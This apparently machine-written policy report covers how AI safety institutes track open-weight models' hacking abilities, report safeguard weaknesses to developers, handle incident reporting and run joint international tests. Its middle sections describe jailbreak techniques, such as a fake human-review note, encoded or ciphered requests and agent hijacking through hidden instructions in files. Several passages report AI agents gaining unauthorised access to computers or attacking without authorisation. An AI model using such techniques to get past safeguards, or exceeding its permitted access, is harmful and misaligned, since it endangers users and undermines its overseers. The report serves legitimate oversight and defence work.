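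Most of the difference comes from the date to which each organisation counts the lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from several tests. That score falls between those of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Counting from those releases to October gives a lag of six to seven months. AISI would have counted to the release of GLM-5.3, which was public by 17 September, when the US center published its assessment. That gives a lag of roughly five to six months at most, which is within AISI's range. Counting AISI's own results to July, when it published them, would change its range from 4 to 7 months to about 5 to 8.

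An institute can measure the lag from release to release, which shows how long defenders had before an ability became available to download. It can also count to the present, which shows how old the best freely available ability is today. This second figure rises every month until a better open-weight model appears. To tell whether the lag is changing, the institute has to use one method throughout.

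The choice of tests also affects the measured lag. CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May and found a lag of about eight months across several fields, according to the news site Signal and Syntax. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the same model was only five months behind.

It isn't clear whether open-weight models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in other work. The US center found GLM-5.2 closer in hacking than overall. Epoch AI's finding suggests the opposite, with an average lag in general ability of only four months for the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also gives a short general lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

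### From lag to warning period

Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, an institute can use a closed model's results as a warning. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in April and the lag is 4 to 7 months, defenders should expect an open-weight model with the same ability between August and November. Until then, the closed model's developer can limit misuse.

| Closed model | Open-weight model with similar hacking ability | Months between them | Basis |
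|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 5 | AISI's short tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 | AISI's short tasks; CAISI's tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GLM-5.3 (by September 2026) | about 5 | Anthropic's analysis |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | 5 | AISI's new simulated networks |

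The Mythos Preview case shows what defenders can do before similar capabilities spread. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

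Both models have this ability, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview scores 165 on Epoch's hacking index, while GLM-5.3, from Anthropic's competitor Z.ai, scores 160. Open-weight models therefore probably took longer than five months to fully match Mythos Preview.

In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December it had some evidence that open-weight models were keeping up. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and that the gap had broadly held. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

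Defenders get the full lag as warning time only if someone tests the closed model immediately and tells them the results. The next table assumes that the lag is 4 to 7 months and that testing a model and reporting the results takes one month.

| When the institute tests the closed model | Warning left for defenders |
|---|---|
| Before release, with results on release day | 4 to 7 months |
| On release day | 3 to 6 months |
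| In a quarterly round, just after missing the previous one | 0 to 3 months |
| In a half-yearly round, just after missing the previous one | none |

Quarterly testing is enough to follow the trend, but the delay could use up most or all of the warning time. This is the strongest reason to test leading closed models when they are released, even if an institute can't get access earlier. A country could also rely on another institute's results, provided they arrive promptly.

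Some developers offer a model online before they publish its weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the UK and US bodies assessed it in between. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, and its weights followed in November. A few weeks is too little time to fix much software, but defenders can learn which abilities will soon be permanently available.

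Open-weight models can also make an attack cheaper. At advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus. Defenders should therefore prepare for attacks to become more frequent as well as more capable.

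### Watching how people use agents

Capability tests can't show what people do with AI. In spring 2026, AISI published a study of 177,000 software tools that let AI agents do things outside their own conversations, such as read a file or make a payment. The study aimed to find out what tasks agents were performing and to give governments a way to keep monitoring them.

Studying tools is a practical way to follow agents because an institute doesn't need to see anyone's private conversations. If developers start building many tools for moving money, for instance, the institute can design tests of how agents handle payments before this use becomes common. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already found that people were increasingly trusting agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets.

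A list of tools is still an indirect measure. One popular tool may account for much of what agents do, while many others may have few users. The list also doesn't show whether agents succeed or cause harm, and criminals are unlikely to publish their tools. Developers' usage records would show more of this, but an institute needs permission to see them. Incident reports, covered in the next section, can show some of the harm that a list of tools misses.

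Surveys can cover uses of AI that involve no tools. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Hacking and biology tests would not have detected this, but it may matter for the institute's work on how AI influences people.

### Asking experts where research is heading

Institutes also need to know what to test next. In 2024, AISI funded Epoch AI to ask AI researchers whether AI would automate their own field and how to test for it. In autumn 2025, AISI published lessons from interviews with experts about what was stopping AI from automating most intellectual work. In May 2026, it published a report on how humans might lose the ability to oversee AI systems.

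Interviews with experts can identify a danger before any public model has the relevant ability, which test suites and usage records can't do. They also cost little, since a few well-connected people can do much of the work. But experts disagree, as the researchers in the Epoch AI interviews did, and an interview can't establish what a model can do. Institutes would get more from these interviews if they recorded dated predictions and compared them with later test results, to see which experts had judged the pace of progress well and which obstacles had turned out to be minor.

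### Where monitoring fails

Some of the strongest models have reached the limit of what AISI's short hacking tasks can measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The trend has therefore become least certain for the most capable models, which are the ones governments most need it for.

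Tests that are too easy can also hide a gap between models. On one mathematics test in the US assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview 99.5 percent, but on the private software test they scored 41.7 and 80.1 percent. A government that saw only the mathematics results might conclude that the Chinese model had caught up.

An institute has to add harder tests before the old ones become too easy, but a new test has no earlier results to compare against. The institute can link the two by running both on the same models for a while. It can then use item response theory to put old and new results on one scale, as the US center does. This takes some extra computing, and it works only while some models still fail part of the old test and pass part of the new one.

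Token limits affect the trend as well as individual scores, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. Suppose, for example, that last year's best model had a time horizon of 20 minutes with either a small or large token budget, while this year's has 2 hours with the small one and 14 hours with the large one. The doubling time would be 4.6 months with the small budget and 2.2 months with the large one. AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens so it can compare models over time. An institute could run a second series with a larger budget on the best few models each quarter, to check whether the gap between the two series is growing.

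Better tests don't help an institute measure unreleased models it can't access. If hacking horizons double every 4.7 months and a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, horizons inside the company could be 1.6 times as long as those of any public model. A sudden jump in capabilities would make the difference larger. Anthropic didn't offer Mythos Preview to the public, so an institute that relied on public access could not have measured it in April, and its record of frontier capabilities would have been out of date.

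## Sharing information with those who can act

To share information, an institute first needs a finding worth sharing, then a secure way to send it and a recipient who can act on it. These requirements add to the cost of sharing, which looks like the cheapest of an institute's three activities because a finished report costs almost nothing to copy. How much each requirement costs depends on where the information is going.

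| Flow | Who sends what | Who can act | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to developers | Institutes send details of weak safeguards | The developer's engineers | Specialists' time, and protecting confidential material | The developer blocks one attack but not similar ones, or nobody checks the repair |
| Briefings | Institutes send results and warnings | Ministers, security agencies, infrastructure operators | Staff who can explain the findings, often with security clearance | The briefing is too vague, or misses the people who run the systems |
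| Publication | Institutes release results and methods | Researchers, other governments, companies choosing a model | Checking the results and removing dangerous details | Officials block it, or the details help attackers |
| Incident reports | Developers and victims describe what went wrong | Regulators, institutes, other possible victims | Reading the reports and following them up | Companies stay silent, or nobody has time to read |

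### Reporting weaknesses to developers

The best-documented cases come from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the British and American bodies had found in their products. Both companies had an interest in presenting the work as a success. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mostly refers readers to the companies' own accounts, so there is little independent detail to compare with those accounts.

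The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute repeatedly attacked prototypes and OpenAI strengthened them after each round. The attacks were meant to find universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past safeguards for almost any harmful request. The teams met about once a week.

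Anthropic gave both bodies several versions of its classifiers, separate filters that detect attempts to misuse a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists weaknesses that the testers found before and after release. The table shows some of the findings at both companies.

| Company | Weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks got past its monitoring | Used the jailbreaks to measure and improve the monitoring |
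| OpenAI | Faulty settings let harmful material in or out without any check | Changed the product's settings |
| OpenAI | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent could let an attacker take over a user's session | Fixed both within one business day |
| Anthropic | A false note saying that a human had reviewed the content fooled the classifier | Patched |
| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges in an encoded form | Redesigned the safeguards |
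| Anthropic | Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection |

The US center found the two ChatGPT Agent flaws in the released product. Its staff first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where that person had logged in. A report of the two flaws alone might have seemed unimportant, so building a complete attack probably helped get them fixed so quickly.

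The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports during the biological work. OpenAI says that it assessed and ranked them, and it describes several kinds of repair. It does not say that it completed all the repairs before releasing GPT-5, although CEPA says it did. The clearest sign of progress is that attacks became much harder. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

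This work depended on material that the companies don't release. OpenAI switched off its account bans for the testers and showed them the written reasoning of its safety monitors. Anthropic provided unprotected models, documents on how its safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores as each attack ran. This access let the testers find faults much faster than an outsider could, but the material also amounts to a guide to defeating the safeguards of leading models. An institute that leaked it would do real damage and would probably not receive such material again.

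A developer may block one attack but leave the model open to similar ones. Anthropic avoided this with the encoded jailbreak by redesigning its safeguards, which takes much more work than a patch. In later testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the UK institute found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of the system card. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

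Sometimes the institute can't confirm that a fix worked. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI updated them several times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. An institute should therefore reserve time for a second test when it plans the first, even though developers are often busiest just before a launch.

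Developers can do some of the searching themselves. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to the safety document for its next model, *GPT-5.6*. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, or a tenth of the US center's annual appropriation. An institute can't match that volume of searching, so it adds more by contributing what the company lacks, such as intelligence about real attackers or specialists who can combine ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in AI.

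### Briefing government and infrastructure operators

The US center shares findings inside government partly through TRAINS, a group it chairs on testing AI for national security. TRAINS began in November 2024 with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The members also develop tests and red-team together, which makes findings easier to pass on because a laboratory that helped design a test already knows what the result means.

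Officials outside such a group may hear much less. IFP says that briefings to American policymakers are infrequent because the government has too few experts, and that the briefings that do happen tend to be "high-level and sanitized". It also says that some important questions go unanswered, including whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Officials can't be briefed on this until someone has tested the systems, and whoever briefs them must be cleared to discuss the results.

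The UK institute has combined briefings with exercises. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), says it ran several exercises with national security partners and other departments to help them plan for new AI abilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. Beaumont doesn't say what the exercises changed. But unlike a written briefing, an exercise can show that two departments each expect the other to act, or that nobody has the authority to do so.

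Infrastructure operators are harder to reach because there are many of them and most are outside government. In July 2026 the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities that AI has found. Its aims include avoiding duplicated work and coordinating the response, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group includes developers of open models, though the White House didn't name them. It follows from President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which called for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

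The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) exists to help infrastructure operators defend themselves, but its role is less clear. In the spring, it still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the announcement. The June order gave it a part in developing classified tests of AI models, but in October, Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found it absent from the government's latest AI security project. If CISA stays out of this work, agencies with excellent secret information but fewer contacts among utilities and hospitals will have to find other ways to warn them.

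Even a prompt warning may not reach the person who can repair the system. In a spring 2026 letter to the Department of Homeland Security, published by Senate Democrats, a senator asked how fixes would reach the right owners of state and local systems, and how the department would help those owners and their suppliers apply the fixes quickly. These operators often depend on a supplier to update their software, so an institute's finding may have to pass to a federal agency, then a sharing center, a town and finally a contractor. A delay at any point reduces the few months of warning that a closed model can give.

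*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center. Fusion centers combine information held by different agencies, which could help officials connect a test result with signs of a real attack. But a new center would need the kind of analysts the US government already finds hard to hire, and operators would still have to repair their own systems.

### The American halt on publication

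On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the US center to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the administration put the new executive order into effect. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results inside government.

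The order also made secrecy more permanent. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, objected to the reported halt. Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the two officials to let the center publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and that the center's earlier reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

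The center published an assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute later that month, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. In October it helped publish the guidance on incidents during AI training. In November ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. Taken literally, the claim that it had stopped publishing is too broad.

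The most likely explanation is that the halt applied mainly to reports on American models. All three later assessments cover Chinese models, and ABC News says that Congress asked about missing reports on "certain AI systems". Publishing a Chinese model's results also fits the center's mandate to assess foreign competitors and reveals nothing an American company shared in confidence. Another possibility is that officials approved exceptions one at a time. The government hasn't published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown.

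Reports on Chinese models can still provide some information about American ones, as the comparison scores in the GLM-5.2 assessment did. But outsiders no longer get a regular account of where the American models are dangerous or poorly protected. If this continues, the center's public record will detail the faults of Chinese models but contain little about the models that most American companies and agencies use. Buyers could easily take the lack of reports on American models as a sign that those models tested well.

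### How much to keep secret

Institutes have good reasons to withhold some findings. If they report that one model is unusually good at a certain attack, criminals learn which model to use, and publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has blocked it. Test questions lose their value if they get into a model's training data. Some tests also draw on secret knowledge of weapons or of how foreign intelligence services operate. Developers may stop sharing unreleased models and details of their safeguards if they expect a government report to describe them.

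Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency has both the access and the technical knowledge to catch an error. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards. These centers already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they don't depend on money from the AI companies. Checking would take extra time, but it wouldn't require publishing anything secret.

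Under the same proposal, NIST would publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the infrastructure companies that can receive powerful models early. Companies that don't know the criteria can't tell whether they qualify or what to improve. The government's testing framework has a similar problem. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted in August that developers who weren't briefed would find it hard to decide whether to take part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration refused to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

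An institute can avoid most of this conflict by deciding separately whether to publish each part of a report. It can usually publish the score, the token budget, the number of attempts and the main doubts about the result, and withhold the prompts and attack code. It can also delay disclosing a fault until it has been fixed. Anthropic patched its classifiers before telling the public that a false claim of human review had got past them. The UK institute has continued to publish unflattering results about American models, including GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations, and still gets access to new models.

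Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software have long followed the practice of telling the supplier first and publishing once a repair is available. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have studied how far this practice can be adapted to AI safeguards. One difficulty is deciding when the repair is complete. A supplier can often correct a line of faulty code, but a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave others like it. If an institute waited until no similar attack worked, it might never publish, so publishing a fixed period after the first report seems more practical.

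An institute has the least reason for secrecy about open-weight models, because criminals can run their own tests and the developer hasn't shared anything in confidence. It has little to withhold about these models beyond its test questions and the details of successful attacks.

### Sharing the tools as well as the results

An institute can also publish its testing software. The UK institute released Inspect, its framework for testing language models, in April 2024. Inspect handles the steps most tests share, such as sending tasks to a model, giving it tools and scoring its answers. The institute later added dozens of ready-made tests and separate software for building sandboxes, running hacking tests and reading transcripts. In June 2026, it released an *Engineering Playbook* with more of the software behind its own research.

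Beaumont says that governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools. That doesn't show how much money the tools have saved, but assumed numbers can give an idea. If such a framework took five engineers a year to build, at IFP's rate of $350,000 each, the labor would cost $1.75 million.

| | Ten institutes build their own | One builds it and nine adapt it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $17.5 million | $1.75 million |
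| Adapting (half a year of one engineer's time for each of nine institutes) | none | $1.6 million |
| Maintaining and supporting it for others (two engineers for a year) | not included | $0.7 million |
| Total | $17.5 million | about $4 million |

Nearly all of the saving goes to the nine other institutes. The institute that releases the software pays for the support, although it may get useful corrections and additions in return. A government therefore has good reason to count tools among its institute's achievements. An institute judged only on the number of models it tests would have little reason to spend two engineers' time helping others.

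Shared tools also make results easier to compare, since two institutes that use the same software can rule it out as the cause of any difference between their scores. But an error in that software may affect both institutes' results. An institute should keep its most sensitive tasks private, even if it publishes the software that runs them.

### Incident reports coming in

Incident reports reveal problems that tests miss, such as an attack that nobody thought to simulate. But the UK institute seems to have no dedicated route for infrastructure operators to submit them. In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked how the institute systematically learned of incidents involving autonomous AI in critical infrastructure. The minister described the institute's work with developers and its advice to other departments, but mentioned no such route (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

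The AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) for the United States. Similar centers already serve industries such as finance and water. As IFP describes it, a bank or utility that suffered an AI-enabled attack would tell the center, which would alert the others so they could protect themselves. In February 2026 the plan for the center was still a draft memo with no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

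California and the EU instead legally require developers to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers "critical safety incidents". The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

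| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC (proposed) | Infrastructure operators and AI companies | The center, which alerts other members | None set | No |
| California | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| EU | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, except for the code's deadlines |
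| Paris Call | Signatories | Shared alerts | None | No |

The schemes would also collect different information. The AI-ISAC would receive reports from victims of attacks that used AI, whichever model the attacker chose. The California and EU duties apply to developers, who may not know that a criminal has used their model, especially if it is open-weight. To learn about both kinds of incident, a country needs reports from victims as well as developers.

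The legal definitions leave gaps too. In California, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into another company's computers and stole data, its developer wouldn't have to report it under that part of the definition, although another part covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The EU code is broader here because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches linked to a model.

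The number of official reports received so far is unclear. California's first public summary is not due until January 2027 and will give anonymous totals. In November, the European Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests that the reports it had received were incomplete. Companies have disclosed some cases publicly. For example, Anthropic reported three in July 2026 in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers.

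There may also be too few people to read the reports. The AI Office's 36 evaluation staff also have other duties. California sends reports to an emergency agency, which may need outside help to interpret them. CISA was trying to fill its "depleted ranks" in February, according to Cybersecurity Dive. IFP expects the US center to have enough staff to analyse AI-ISAC reports only under its $84 million plan.

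Companies also need to feel safe enough to report. The Department of Homeland Security's new council for discussing threats to infrastructure lacks the legal protection that its predecessor gave participants. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the organization's security chief warns that legal risk keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents. On 12 November, a US task force considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information was then about to expire, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

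Having too many reporting channels can discourage companies from sharing information as much as having none. CISA published a voluntary procedure for sharing AI incidents in January 2025 (CISA, 2025). In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC argues for using the existing industry centers. In February 2026, a CISA official said that the government wanted to design the AI-ISAC well enough that industry wouldn't feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". Six months later, Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that an industry alliance planned its own exchange. A company that has just been attacked shouldn't have to work out which of these to call, so one agency could take the first report and pass it to the rest.

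Institutes also have incidents to report. According to OpenAI, the UK institute detected unauthorised activity by its agents on 28 July 2026 and told the company on 3 August. That would be a day late under the EU code's five-day limit for serious breaches, although the code binds only developers and the institute found no real-world harm. Another institute testing the same models during that time could have had the same accident. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when its testing partners should notify it.

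### Is sharing really the cheapest activity?

The OpenAI work allows a rough comparison between the cost of producing findings and the cost of sharing them. If four specialists worked on it full-time for the 14 weeks before GPT-5's release, their time would cost about $377,000 at IFP's rate. If they spent 15 hours writing each of 12 reports and all attended a one-hour meeting every week, the writing and meetings would take 236 hours and cost about $46,000. Sharing would then account for 12 percent of the total, and producing the findings for the other 88 percent.

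Sharing findings becomes expensive when there are many of them and someone has to judge each one. In 2025 the UK institute took part in an exercise that attacked AI agents and found 62,000 vulnerabilities. At 15 minutes each, a specialist would need 15,500 hours to read them all, which is more than eight years of work and would cost about $3 million. Software can group similar findings, but the recipient still has to decide which groups matter. A dozen clear reports with working attacks are probably more useful to a developer than thousands of unsorted ones.

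Acting on a warning takes work that doesn't appear in the institute's budget, and the amount varies widely between recipients. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent for every user in a day because it controlled the product. A flaw in software that thousands of hospitals and utilities run may require thousands of separate updates, some on equipment that is hard to take out of service. An institute that warns only the operators might therefore achieve less than one that first contacts the software's supplier, or helps a national cyber agency write instructions that a small utility can follow.

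An institute can save most of the 88 percent by passing on others' findings. A small team without access to unreleased models could read the British and American results, work out which ones affect its own country's banks or power companies, and explain them in the local language. The main risk is that the team depends on what larger institutes publish, and the American halt shows how quickly some of this information can stop coming.

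## Dividing the work among countries

A small institute doesn't need to measure how well a model writes attack code if a larger one has already published a careful result, because the model is the same in every country. Its staff can do more good by working on questions that foreign testers can't answer or have little reason to ask, mostly about the country's own languages, laws, infrastructure and secrets.

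### What a country has to test for itself

A model may behave differently in another language, and it takes a fluent speaker to work out why. Canadian researchers found that two AI agents were harder to hijack in Farsi than in English, as Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). The agents were probably worse at following the attacker's instructions in Farsi rather than more careful, and the researchers expect the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

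Laws and customs affect what counts as a failure. In the same exercise, it was unclear whether an agent could safely send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. A country's privacy law may settle the question there, but testers in other countries may reach a different answer.

Countries need to test their own infrastructure because testers must have access to the systems, and few governments would let a foreign institute search theirs. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, set up a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks. Narayan said that advanced models had found over 1,000 potential weaknesses in two trials (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

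Handling classified material is another reason for a country to keep some experts of its own. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute, even though the EU's AI Office already supervises general-purpose models. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026), Pralle, Frei and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, not by the exposure of one member state, and that national security remains each state's responsibility. They expect the German institute to give ministries regular assessments, some of which might draw on classified material. Until the institute can provide these, Germany depends heavily on what foreign institutes choose to share.

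### The international network

The main forum for this cooperation began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have institutes but aren't members.

In December 2025, after a meeting the US center hosted in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The change narrowed the network's purpose to the science of testing, which members can discuss without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or how to regulate it. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement from the British technology department (DSIT), attributes the new focus to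 long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

The members published their first points of agreement in February 2026, drawing on the San Diego talks. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. The members agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, check the quality of their results even when resources are short, and report uncertainty. They also agreed that testers should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures. Few testers would object to these points. The members couldn't agree on how flexible report templates should be, and left open what to prioritise and how much to disclose.

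In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first detailed guidance for outside organisations that test AI. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) recommends always grading models' answers the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to measure the most each model can do. It also recommends comparing automatic grades with human grades on a representative sample.

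The guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people, which are among the most important tests for a national security institute. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A small institute could use the guidance to avoid basic mistakes, but would need other help with the hardest tests. The members plan to work on agents next.

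Three institutes also published advice on questions left open in February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI systems rather than models alone, and Canada's wrote about what testers should disclose. France's institute wrote about working with limited resources, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French institute suggests first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

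### What the joint exercises taught

The network has also run joint tests. Its second exercise, reported in June 2025, covered ordinary conversations in several languages. The third, reported that July, tested agents and was the network's largest so far. Every current member except the United States took part in it, although the hacking tests used software from the US center.

| | Fraud and information leakage | Cybersecurity |
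|---|---|---|
| Lead | Singapore | UK |
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |
| Models tested as agents | One closed and one open-weight | Two open-weight |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 119 hacking challenges |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 |

The languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. In a third group, the request was innocent but easy to handle unsafely, as when a user asks the agent to post some messages and doesn't realize that one contains a password. The tools were simulated, so a mistake couldn't harm anyone.

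The closed model passed an average of 46 percent of the tasks across languages, and the open-weight model passed 23 percent. In the earlier exercise on conversations, the best results were about 99 percent. The models and tasks differed, so the gap between the two exercises is only a hint that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

A low pass rate also didn't necessarily mean that an agent was dangerous. An agent failed an innocent task if it refused to help. On tasks that were easy to handle unsafely, it also failed if it couldn't use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. The French team concluded that a single pass rate for all three kinds of task was extremely difficult to interpret, and recommended a separate rate for each.

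The exercise didn't establish which languages are safest. Models did slightly better in English overall, but the pattern varied by model and kind of task. With 156 tasks and one attempt at each, chance alone could move a pass rate by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The closed model's English score also differs between chapters, at 57 percent in the Canadian team's and 60 percent in the French team's.

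The exercise was more informative about grading. Two other language models rated the agents' behaviour, and people then rated it separately. Depending on the language, one model's ratings differed from the people's in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other's in 23 to 41 percent. The differences tended to be most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually too lenient, and both misclassified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the people. Newer models may be better at grading, but an institute would still need native speakers to check their ratings.

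Translation also caused problems. A task might refer to a tool by a translated name when the tool still had its English one, so the agent couldn't use it. Teams also had to adapt details to local life; the Hindi team, for instance, replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money. A larger institute could supply the original test but would need local help to make the translation realistic.

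In the cybersecurity tests, the institutes changed one setting at a time. The choice of test set affected success far more than changes to the prompt or tools. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. The exercise report's closing advice mixes up the two models. Running ten attempts instead of five barely reduced uncertainty.

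When testers took away the tool for running Python code, both models usually found another way to run it. On the larger set of tasks, this led one model to use about 13 times as many extra tokens and the other about 120 times as many.

Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, but this result soon went out of date because later models benefited greatly from much larger budgets. Seah and colleagues had warned that this might happen, and their advice to measure success at several budgets before choosing one is still useful.

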